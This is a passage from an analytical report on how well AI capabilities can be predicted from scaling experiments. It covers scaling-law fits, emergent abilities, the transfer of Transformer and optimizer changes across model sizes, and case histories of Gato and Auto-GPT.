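An error in the exponents matters more the further the developer extrapolates. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of each exponent at about 0.02. If a forecast matches the small model's loss exactly but uses exponents that are both too low by 0.02, its estimate of the reducible loss will be 2% too high after a tenfold increase in compute, 5% after a hundredfold increase and 7% after a thousandfold increase. The 7% error changes the loss itself by only 0.015, but a developer would need about 1.5 times as much compute to reduce the loss by that much.

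Real fits can go further wrong, because errors in the other constants add to this. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the program Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the formula had stopped too early. The original and corrected constants give almost the same loss for the small model in the example, but they diverge as compute increases:

| Compute relative to the small model | Loss with corrected constants | Loss with original constants | Difference |
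|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.530 | 2.531 | less than 0.001 |
| 10 | 2.290 | 2.281 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 2.131 | 2.106 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 2.025 | 1.983 | 0.042 |

If the corrected constants are right, reaching a loss of 1.983 would take about 3.5 times as much compute as the original constants imply. Checking the two formulas against the 1-billion-parameter model could not have revealed this problem.

The original fit's confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

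### A better recipe for the same compute

Hoffmann and colleagues studied how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any additional compute to make the model larger. Given 1,000 times the compute, they recommended a model about 155 times larger, trained on only 6.5 times as much text.

To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets, the largest being 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving the larger models less text so that the total compute stayed the same. The smallest models had too few parameters and the largest had too little training, so the lowest loss was at a size in between. As the budget increased, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate. Two other methods gave similar results.

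They then extended the trend almost 200-fold, to the compute used to train Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The trend implied that a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would have made better use of the same compute. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with an average accuracy of 67.6% compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

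This was an advance prediction of which model would be better, not of a specific score. The evidence also comes from only two large models. Chinchilla used a newer training algorithm than Gopher, which improved results in smaller tests, so the split between model size and training data may not explain the whole difference.

Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because they used the same learning-rate schedule for every model. This schedule controls how much each training step changes the model, and it works best when it matches the planned length of training. Losses they measured partway through a long schedule were worse than shorter, properly planned runs would have achieved, which made small amounts of data look less useful than they were. Many of their models were also very small, which matters because Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best allocation shifts slightly with scale,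 so fits to the smallest and largest models give different estimates of the best model size.

Kaplan's law had still predicted GPT-3's loss well, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 in much the same way as the models behind the law. A scaling law describes what a particular training recipe will achieve, and developers can find a better recipe. A curve fitted to a prototype may therefore underestimate later progress, even if it is accurate for the prototype's own recipe.

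Developers now often depart from Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on much more text is cheaper to run afterwards.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two kinds of prediction made before the result was known. The first was a prediction of GPT-4's final loss on some of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

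The second prediction was about how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs, measured on a set of problems called HumanEval. OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It let each model make many attempts at each problem and averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, because weak models would have scored close to zero on the hard problems if only first attempts counted. On this measure, going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 is as large an improvement as going from one in 10 to certain success.

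OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest group.

The results are impressive, but other researchers can't fully check them because OpenAI published graphs without giving the size of the prediction errors in numbers, and did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute. The 15 excluded problems are also the most useful for forecasting a jump, because small models almost never solved them. OpenAI reported no advance prediction for the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%.

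Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge if a bet was a good idea, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have got the direction wrong.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. Scores stay near chance as compute increases, then rise sharply. Forecasters can't tell from the near-chance scores when the rise will come, or whether it will come at all.

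Wei and colleagues list 137 emergent abilities in an appendix, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences. In one of their examples, a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored near zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. LaMDA, a family of models from Google, stayed near zero until about 10²³ FLOP.

The most instructive example is Word in Context, a test of word meanings on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's left-to-right design was the cause. Chinchilla also failed the test. Google's PaLM, which has the same left-to-right design, then did better than chance at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute. The suspected cause was plausible but wrong, or at least incomplete, because more scale was enough to improve the result.

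But scale may not eventually fix every failure. In 2022, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than guessing on dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. The amount of compute at which an ability appears can also vary. In one experiment, training models to follow written instructions helped only at about 68 billion parameters, but Wei and colleagues note that other researchers soon got similar behaviour from smaller models of a different design.

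### Are the jumps caused by the scoring?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Exact scoring gives no credit for an almost correct answer, so steady improvement can look like sudden success.

A sharp jump in accuracy can come from steadier improvement on each part of an answer. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a benchmark on which accuracy rose from 1% with 6 billion parameters to 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Suppose each answer had five digits and the model had the same independent chance p of getting each one right. It would then get the whole answer right with probability p⁵, and the three scores would correspond to values of p of 40%, 60% and 96%. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer's team gave credit for individual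 digits in real addition problems, performance also improved gradually as models grew.

This explains some of the jumps, but probably not all. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't involve long answers that could be partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the explanation on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. It replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Performance on both measures still began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level.

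*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces much of the unpredictability of multiple-choice test results to the probability that models give to the wrong choices. For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20% but raise that of a wrong answer from 5% to 30%. It would then get wrong a question that the smaller model got right, despite giving the correct answer a higher probability.

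Even where a smoother measure removes the jump, users may still experience one. An accountant needs every digit of a sum to be right, so for her a model that goes from getting 8% of sums right to 80% has made a capability jump. The smoother measure can help her anticipate the jump, but only if someone chooses it beforehand and works out how it relates to the score she cares about. Wei and colleagues found that loss on six emergent tasks was already improving while the ordinary scores were flat, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

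### How many tasks scale predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, estimated something close to a base rate. They checked whether scores on each of the 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues followed a simple curve as the model's loss on held-out text fell. Scores followed such a curve on only 18 tasks (39%).

The other 28 tasks did not have easily predictable curves. On some, larger models did worse, or scores reversed direction as models grew. Others had very noisy scores, no visible trend, or a sudden breakthrough. The 39% is therefore the share of tasks with an easily predictable curve, and the share on which models improved may well be higher. The 39% is also imprecise because it is based on only 46 tasks. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 54%.

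Lourie and colleagues also found that trends can depend on details of the experiment. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, where at least three showed a different trend. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models' losses were too similar to reveal one.

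Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They did 130 training runs at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and predicted scores on 12 benchmarks directly from compute with the formula

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. The curve starts slowly, rises faster in the middle and levels off near 100%. With an invented α of 0.3, a model that scores 1% would reach 10% with ten times the compute, 31% with a hundred times and 56% with a thousand times.

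The researchers fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of larger models left out of the fit. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things:

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
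|---|---|---|
| Models | Existing models from other researchers | Own models, trained with one consistent procedure |
| Tasks | 46, including some from BIG-Bench | 12 popular benchmarks |
| Basis for the prediction | Loss on held-back text | Training compute |
| Models scoring near chance | Included | Excluded if less than 5 points above chance |
| Question | Does a simple curve fit the scores? | How large is the error for bigger models? |

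Controlling the procedure removes many of the differences that made the trends in the first paper unstable. Apple's team also included mathematics and code in the training text, which probably helped small models score above zero on those benchmarks. Leaving out models near chance removes the flat part of the curve, where emergent abilities are hard to predict. This is a reasonable way to predict how an ability will improve when small models already show some of it, but it doesn't help predict an ability that none of them has.

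The largest held-back runs also used only 6.7 times as much compute as the upper limit for the fit. A small error in α matters little over that range but a lot over a thousandfold increase. In the invented example, lowering α from 0.3 to 0.25 reduces the thousandfold prediction from 56% to 44%, and raising α to 0.35 increases it to 66%. Apple's results are good evidence that a developer can predict the next, somewhat larger model, but they provide little evidence about predictions over an increase like the 4,500-fold one from GPT-1 to GPT-3.

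Many other researchers predict scores in two stages, first predicting loss from compute and then converting the loss into a score. Krajewski and colleagues argue that errors from the two stages add up. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the constants for one model and benchmark don't carry over to others. A developer who has worked out how scores on a law exam rise with compute has to start again for a medical exam.

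### Three newer approaches

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models varying amounts of extra information that makes each question easier, so that even small models that would otherwise score near zero get some questions right. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, which provides a trend to extrapolate. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the method predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² FLOP.

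This is the strongest evidence so far that an ability can be predictable even when small models appear to lack it. Robotics teams could try something similar by giving a robot a shirt that is already half folded, then one that is a quarter folded, and so on. They would have to show that success with less and less help predicts success with none, which has so far been shown only for questions in text.

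In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network to predict accuracy instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on 9,504 records of how accuracy changed while other models were training. Given the first 20% of a new training run, the network predicts the scores for the rest. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. The network also gave a range for each prediction, and about 78% of actual scores fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

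Going from 20% of a run to the end increases compute only fivefold, and the model stays the same size. The network can therefore help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but Hu and colleagues did not test whether it can predict a large model from small ones.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of models that others had released. For each level of training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below. This gives a rough ceiling on what developers can currently achieve with that much compute, including gains from later training to follow instructions or solve problems. They then checked whether the ceiling from one period still held in the next.

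The ceiling on scores for a given amount of initial training compute held for newer models on four of six benchmarks, with between 96% and 100% of them scoring below it. On difficult mathematics problems the ceiling kept rising, so developers were getting better results from the same amount of compute. Before later training, the models scored well below the ceiling in mathematics, which suggests that improvements in that later stage mattered a lot. A forecaster who looked only at the rising scores could easily have credited scale with gains that came partly from better techniques.

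Each of these tests involved predicting only about three months ahead. Zhang and colleagues also restricted them to levels of compute that the earlier models had covered. The results show that the relation between compute and scores can be stable for a while, but not whether it continues at larger scales.

### Why loss is easier to predict than an ability

Loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, so gains on one kind of text and setbacks on another tend to cancel out. An ability may affect only a tiny share of those predictions. Suppose one token in 100,000 is part of the answer to an addition problem, and a model raises the probability it gives the right token in those answers from 10% to 95%. It has gone from nearly useless to fairly good at addition, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.00002. That is far too small to notice next to the drop of 0.5 from a thousandfold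 increase in compute in the worked example above.

To predict a specific ability, a forecaster therefore has to measure that ability in small models. OpenAI could predict the HumanEval results because its small models occasionally solved the problems and its metric could detect rare successes. Hints can extend this approach to harder tasks. In both cases, the prediction comes from testing models of several sizes on the task itself, and a company with a single prototype doesn't have those models.

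If every model on the ladder scores zero, and nobody has found a measure that shows progress, the scores are consistent with a larger model either succeeding or failing. GPT-3 and Chinchilla failed at Word in Context before PaLM succeeded, but PaLM also failed on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks. In 2021, a forecaster looking only at the scores could not have told which tasks PaLM would succeed at.

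## Experiments on whether new methods keep their advantage at larger scale

Predictions from a series of small models of different sizes assume that the design stays the same as size increases. But many prototypes are new designs, and their developers expect them to beat the standard method at full scale because they beat it in a small test. Researchers have tested this expectation for language models by comparing published improvements under the same conditions.

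These comparisons are the closest thing to an experimental base rate for AI prototypes, because they start from a list of ideas and report the failures too. But the gains are small. Even an excellent result, such as a method that cuts training compute by a quarter, would not be a capability jump.

### Retesting published ideas

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer in a single code base. They compared each with a standard 223-million-parameter model, keeping the other training settings fixed. Most of the changes did not help.

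Their results list 51 variants, of which 15 (29%) finished training with a lower loss than the standard model. Eight of those 15 had more parameters or needed more computation, so only seven of the 51 (14%) beat the standard model without either. Five of the seven were versions of one idea, a gate that controls what passes through part of each layer. The 14% figure slightly understates the success rate, because some of the 51 variants came from methods for making models smaller rather than better.

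Narang and colleagues checked whether wrong implementations or bad settings, the usual defences of a failed method, could explain the failures they saw. They wrote to the inventors of 12 methods, and all six who replied confirmed that the implementation was correct. The team also tried 25 more configurations of one failed method, the Universal Transformer. Its loss partway through training improved from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182 at the same point.

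Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the test with 19 changes, most of them newer, on models with 1.2 billion parameters. Their standard model already included two of the changes that had succeeded in 2021, a gated unit called SwiGLU and a simpler way of rescaling the numbers inside the network. They measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. To estimate how much this average varied by chance, they trained the standard model three times and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

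Six of the 19 changes beat the standard model by more than two standard deviations. With 19 comparisons, however, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless change will look significantly better or worse by luck. After a correction for this, only two of the six were still significantly better. The better of the two raised the average from 48.3% to 49.2%.

Zhao and colleagues then trained some of the models again with 3 billion parameters. Five of the six changes that had won at 1.2 billion were still ahead. The sixth, HybridNorm, was one of the two that had passed the stricter test, but training with it broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion.

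Two other changes with smaller leads at 1.2 billion parameters were also ahead at 3 billion, and the average lead of the seven grew from 0.5 to 1.2 points. All seven leads at 3 billion were measured against a single run of the standard model, so one unlucky run would have inflated them all. But luck is unlikely to explain the leads, because even the smallest was 0.9 points, more than four times the chance variation at the smaller size.

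The ranking of the seven changes was much less stable. The change that ranked first at 3 billion parameters had ranked seventh at 1.2 billion, and the one that ranked first at 1.2 billion fell to sixth. A small test was therefore useful for choosing which changes to keep, but not for choosing the best one.

### Rankings that change with size

A method that does better in small models but worse in large ones would worry forecasters more than a change in the order of the best methods. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) looked for such reversals among ten designs by training more than 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. The plain Transformer improved the most with scale, though it was not the best at every size.

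One of its rivals was the Evolved Transformer, which came out of an automated search for better designs. These are the scores of both on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

| Size | Plain Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16–19 million parameters) | 56.9 | 57.1 | +0.2 |
| Small (60–79 million) | 65.3 | 66.2 | +0.9 |
| Base (about 220 million) | 74.0 | 70.5 | −3.5 |
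| Large (0.7–1.0 billion) | 78.3 | 77.1 | −1.2 |
| XL (2.2–2.9 billion) | 81.5 | 78.3 | −3.2 |

The Evolved Transformer seems to have led at small scale and lost that lead at larger scale, but its early lead was weak. The small version had about 30% more parameters than the model it was compared with, and even at the tiny size it was behind on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. Some of the reversals may also be noise. For example, a Transformer with gated units was 4.0 points behind the plain one on SuperGLUE at the large size, then 1.4 points ahead at XL.

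Performer, a design that reduces the computation needed to process long texts, is a clearer case of poor scaling. Between the base and large sizes, its SuperGLUE score fell from 53.4 to 52.4, while the plain Transformer's rose by more than four points. But Performer had been far behind from the start, so a small test would have given reason to avoid it.

### Do advantages shrink because of scale or because of tuning?

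The best evidence that advantages shrink comes from optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters at each training step. Most developers use AdamW, and inventors of rival optimizers have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten rivals with AdamW, measuring each rival's speed-up by how much more text AdamW needed to reach the same loss.

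Much of the advantage claimed for rival optimizers came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model about twice as fast. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned every optimizer separately on models with 130 to 520 million parameters. Seven of the ten rivals were then generally faster than AdamW, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast.

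The speed-ups also shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the three alternatives to AdamW that Wen and colleagues tested (Muon, Soap and NAdamW) were only about 1.1 times as fast, and the models trained with Muon and NAdamW scored no better on benchmarks than those trained with AdamW. A scaling law fitted to these results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

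Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that many small experiments fail to predict large ones because of poor tuning rather than scale itself. (Lourie also led the 2025 study that found predictable curves on only 39% of downstream tasks.) They trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters, trying many random combinations of settings at each size. They then fitted a scaling law to the best results from the smaller models and checked it on the larger ones.

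With 4 or 16 configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law appeared but predicted poorly, and with 256 it predicted accurately. Small models need a long search because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

The chance that at least one of four random configurations is that good is

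1 − (1 − 0.079)⁴ ≈ 28% at 4 million parameters

1 − (1 − 0.281)⁴ ≈ 73% at 134 million parameters

The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach the same 73%. A developer who tries four configurations at every size will often get a misleadingly bad result from the smallest models, which distorts any curve drawn through them.

Unequal tuning could also produce an advantage that fades with scale. Suppose an inventor tunes a new method carefully but runs the standard method with default settings, and those defaults hurt a small model more than a large one. The gap would then narrow as models grow, even if the two methods were equally good.

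This fits the inflated claims about optimizers, but it can't fully explain the shrinking speed-ups, because Wen and colleagues tuned the smaller models fairly. But for the models with 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated the settings from smaller models. They checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW, so the check would not have revealed slightly wrong settings for Muon or Soap.

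Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tested how much such errors matter. For each optimizer, they worked out how to adjust the learning rate as a network gets wider, so that a training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect rules, their advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

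The error in the settings would not have to be large. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a small difference in loss is worth a lot of training. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), the difference between a speed-up of 1.4 and one of 1.1 is a factor of

(1.4 / 1.1)^0.05 ≈ 1.012

in the loss, or about 1.2%. Settings that raised Muon's loss by 1.2% would be enough to make a constant advantage look like a vanishing one. This is also too small a difference for the tolerance of 0.1 bits per character to detect, so the finding that large models are easier to tune does not rule it out.

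The results of Qiu and colleagues support the tuning explanation but do not prove it. The researchers did not rerun the earlier experiments with better settings, and they acknowledge that differences between the studies make the results hard to reconcile fully. For example, the speed-up of 1.1 came from models trained on eight times the usual amount of text. Before either study appeared, the developers of Kimi K2 had trained a trillion-parameter model with a variant of Muon. This shows that the method works at that size, but not how much compute it saved.

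Lourie and colleagues also applied their approach to an old dispute about where to put normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network to keep training stable. The original Transformer put them after each main step of the computation (post-norm). Developers later moved them before each step (pre-norm), and took nearly three years to settle which was better. Lourie and colleagues trained between 128 and 512 configurations of each design at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. By their comparison, the whole experiment used about as much compute as five training runs of a one-billion-parameter model.

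Pre-norm was easier to tune and scaled better than post-norm over the sizes tested, which is consistent with what most developers now use. Beyond those sizes, which design is better depends on an assumption about the lowest loss each could ever reach. Pre-norm stays ahead if that loss is the same for both, but if each design has its own, the fitted curves eventually cross and post-norm wins. The small models were too far from that minimum to show which assumption is right. The accepted answer was also known before the experiment began, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

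HybridNorm, which broke down at 3 billion parameters, uses post-norm in part of each layer. Post-norm is known to become less stable as layers are added, and the larger version had 28 layers instead of 24, so scale seems to have caused the failure. However, Zhao and colleagues say that different settings might have prevented it. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a method that needs new settings at every size is also harder to scale.

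### Choosing training data with small models

Developers also use small models to choose between collections of training text. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They used models with 60 to 750 million parameters, trained on 25 collections, to predict which collections would be better for a model with 1 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they calculated decision accuracy, the share of pairs of collections whose order was the same for the small and large models. Guessing would give 50%. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 80% would mean 60 pairs in the wrong order.

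Decision accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks, and its main predictor was the ratio of signal to noise. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise is how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training, both divided by the average score. Neither predicted decision accuracy well on its own, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, one model's accuracy varied by 1.7 points near the end of training. A developer choosing between two collections that differ by one point could easily pick the worse one because of when training stopped. Averaging scores from several late points in training improved the predictions, as did replacing accuracy with a continuous measure.

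The same problem affects tests of physical prototypes. Suppose one robot gripper succeeds in 13 of 20 attempts and another in 10 of 20. Two identical grippers would often differ by that much through chance alone.

### How many ideas survive

| Starting list | What counts as survival | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 51 Transformer variants (Narang and colleagues) | Lower loss than the standard model | 15 of 51 (29%) |
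| The same 51 | Lower loss without more parameters or computation | 7 of 51 (14%) |
| 19 Transformer changes (Zhao and colleagues) | Clearly higher benchmark average at 1.2 billion parameters | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| The same 19 | The same, after correcting for the number of tests | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| The 6 winners at 1.2 billion | Still ahead at 3 billion | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| 10 optimizers (Wen and colleagues) | Generally faster than AdamW at up to 520 million parameters | 7 of 10 (70%) |
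| 3 of the faster optimizers | Still faster at 1.2 billion | 3 of 3, but by only about 1.1 times |

Most of the Transformer changes failed when other researchers retested them, before anyone tried to scale them up further. As with nudges, the first published results poorly predicted what others would find. Most of the few changes that passed a fair test were still useful in a somewhat larger model. A forecaster should therefore give much more weight to an independent test of a prototype than to its developers' own comparison.

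The 83% comes from only six cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to almost 100%. Those cases also cover only a 2.5-fold increase in model size, with the same amount of text and therefore about 2.5 times the compute. The 4,500-fold increase from GPT-1 to GPT-3 is equivalent to about nine such steps. If an idea had an independent 83% chance of keeping its advantage at each step, its chance of keeping it through all nine would be about 19%. The true figure is probably higher, since an idea that has kept its advantage through several steps is more likely to keep it at the next, but none of these studies measured it.

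### Ideas that look better at larger scale

Some methods have a larger advantage at larger scale. Algorithmic progress in AI usually means getting the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 20,000 in nine years. It attributes a factor of about 7 to the Transformer, which is a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

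In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for these gains by training small models with and without particular improvements. Multiplying the improvements' separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but combining them saved only 7.9-fold because their effects overlapped. Someone who estimates a prototype's overall advantage from the separate advantages of its components can overestimate it in the same way.

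Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the missing progress could come from methods whose advantage grows with compute. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2017 training budgets gives about 77 times. Most of the smaller improvements since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

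Extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers and dividing compute better between model size and data accounted for 88% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. These figures are uncertain because none of the models in the experiments had more than 30 million parameters. Still, the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a small test could have identified it as the better architecture while badly underestimating how much it would help.

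A method with a similar trend but worse initial results would lose the small test and be missing from most counts of survivors, because inventors seldom publish methods that lost in their own experiments and developers usually scale up only the winners. HyperConnections, a way of linking layers, may be one of the rare published exceptions. Its inventors report gains in a model with 671 billion parameters, but Zhao and colleagues found that it lowered the benchmark average by two points at 1.2 billion and failed to train at 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues had to leave out part of the original design, which could also explain the difference.

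Suppose a laboratory tries 100 ideas on small models, and 20 of them beat the standard method. It scales up those 20, and 10 still help, so the survival rate is 50%. If four of the 80 rejected ideas would also have helped at full scale, the laboratory has missed four of the 14 useful ideas, or 29%, and nothing in its records shows this. To find those four, it would have to test all 80 rejected ideas at full scale, and it ran the small tests to avoid that expense.

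## Case histories of AI prototypes expected to improve with scale

Experiments on Transformer variants and optimizers measure small gains in one kind of model. Histories that follow whole prototypes for several years are closer to what people mean when they call a robot a GPT-1, but there are few of them and they are much messier.

This section includes a system if its makers or a prominent researcher publicly compared it to an early GPT, or said that most of the remaining improvement would come from scale. Systems can meet this rule whether they succeeded or failed, but some selection bias remains because famous claims are easier to find than forgotten ones.

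This section counts a capability jump if, within about three years, people could use later systems for work that the prototype could not do reliably. The later systems may come from other companies, since a forecaster usually cares more about the task than the product. The section also checks each case against the six conditions from the GPT record: an objective that keeps benefiting from more compute, plentiful data, room in the budget, a smooth measure of progress, a stable design and a willing funder.

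### Gato

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single Transformer that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. On about 450 of 604 control tasks it reached at least half of an expert's score. Within days Nando de Freitas, who helped build it, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" People who quote this line usually leave out the list of remaining work that followed it, which included better memory and new kinds of data as well as bigger models.

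Gato certainly had room to grow. It had 1.18 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it for a million steps on batches of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. The usual approximation gives

6 × (1.18 × 10⁹) × (5.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

DeepMind trained Gato in three sizes, and the larger ones did better. GPT-3 had used about 84 times as much training compute as the largest Gato model two years earlier.

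Gato's weak point was its training data. It learned most of its games and simulated tasks by copying specialised agents that were already good at them. To teach it a new task this way, someone first has to build an expert agent for it to copy, and copying does little to make the model better than that expert.

DeepMind did not publish a greatly enlarged Gato. In June 2023 it released RoboCat, which used Gato's design to control robot arms. An early version succeeded 36% of the time on new tasks after 500 demonstrations of each, and training on more varied tasks more than doubled that rate. A month later DeepMind took a different approach with RT-2, training a model that had already learned from web text and images to output robot actions. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

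Many later robot models have followed RT-2's approach. Models that handle text, images and sound together also became ordinary products within three years of de Freitas's remark, but they were developed from large language models. Although he was right that one network would soon do many more things, a company that responded by spending its money on a larger Gato would have chosen the wrong design.

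### Auto-GPT

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT in March 2023. The program gives GPT-4 a goal, then repeatedly asks it for the next step, carries out that step and feeds back the result. Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, called such programs the next frontier of prompt engineering. He was predicting progress but did not tie it to scale, so Auto-GPT fits the rule for inclusion only loosely. This section includes it because it was the best-known early agent and is the clearest example of a prototype that people eventually stopped mocking.

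Auto-GPT performed very badly on the GAIA benchmark, published in November 2023, which consists of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. It correctly answered 14.4% of the easiest questions and 0.4% of the medium-difficulty ones, on which people scored over 90%. GPT-4 on its own answered 9.1% and 2.6%, so running it in a loop apparently lowered its score on the harder questions.

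Three years later, agents could work for days. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six days to work on research questions. The agents rented graphics processors, repaired broken environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an agent built an iPhone app and shipped it without help. Nobody could have used Auto-GPT for these tasks, so agents made a capability jump.

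Auto-GPT had no training objective or data of its own, and its successors improved mostly because laboratories released better models. Those models were better partly because of scale and partly because they were trained to use tools and to reason at length before answering. In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 with its reasoning switched off. It skimmed the literature and within a few days returned papers they call "inscrutable". With reasoning on, the same model read more thoroughly and wrote noticeably better, with no change in its size.

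### Sora

OpenAI wrote in its February 2024 technical report on Sora that scaling video models was a promising path to general simulators of the physical world. That statement is the forecast to score, because the label "GPT-1 moment" came too late to count as a forecast.

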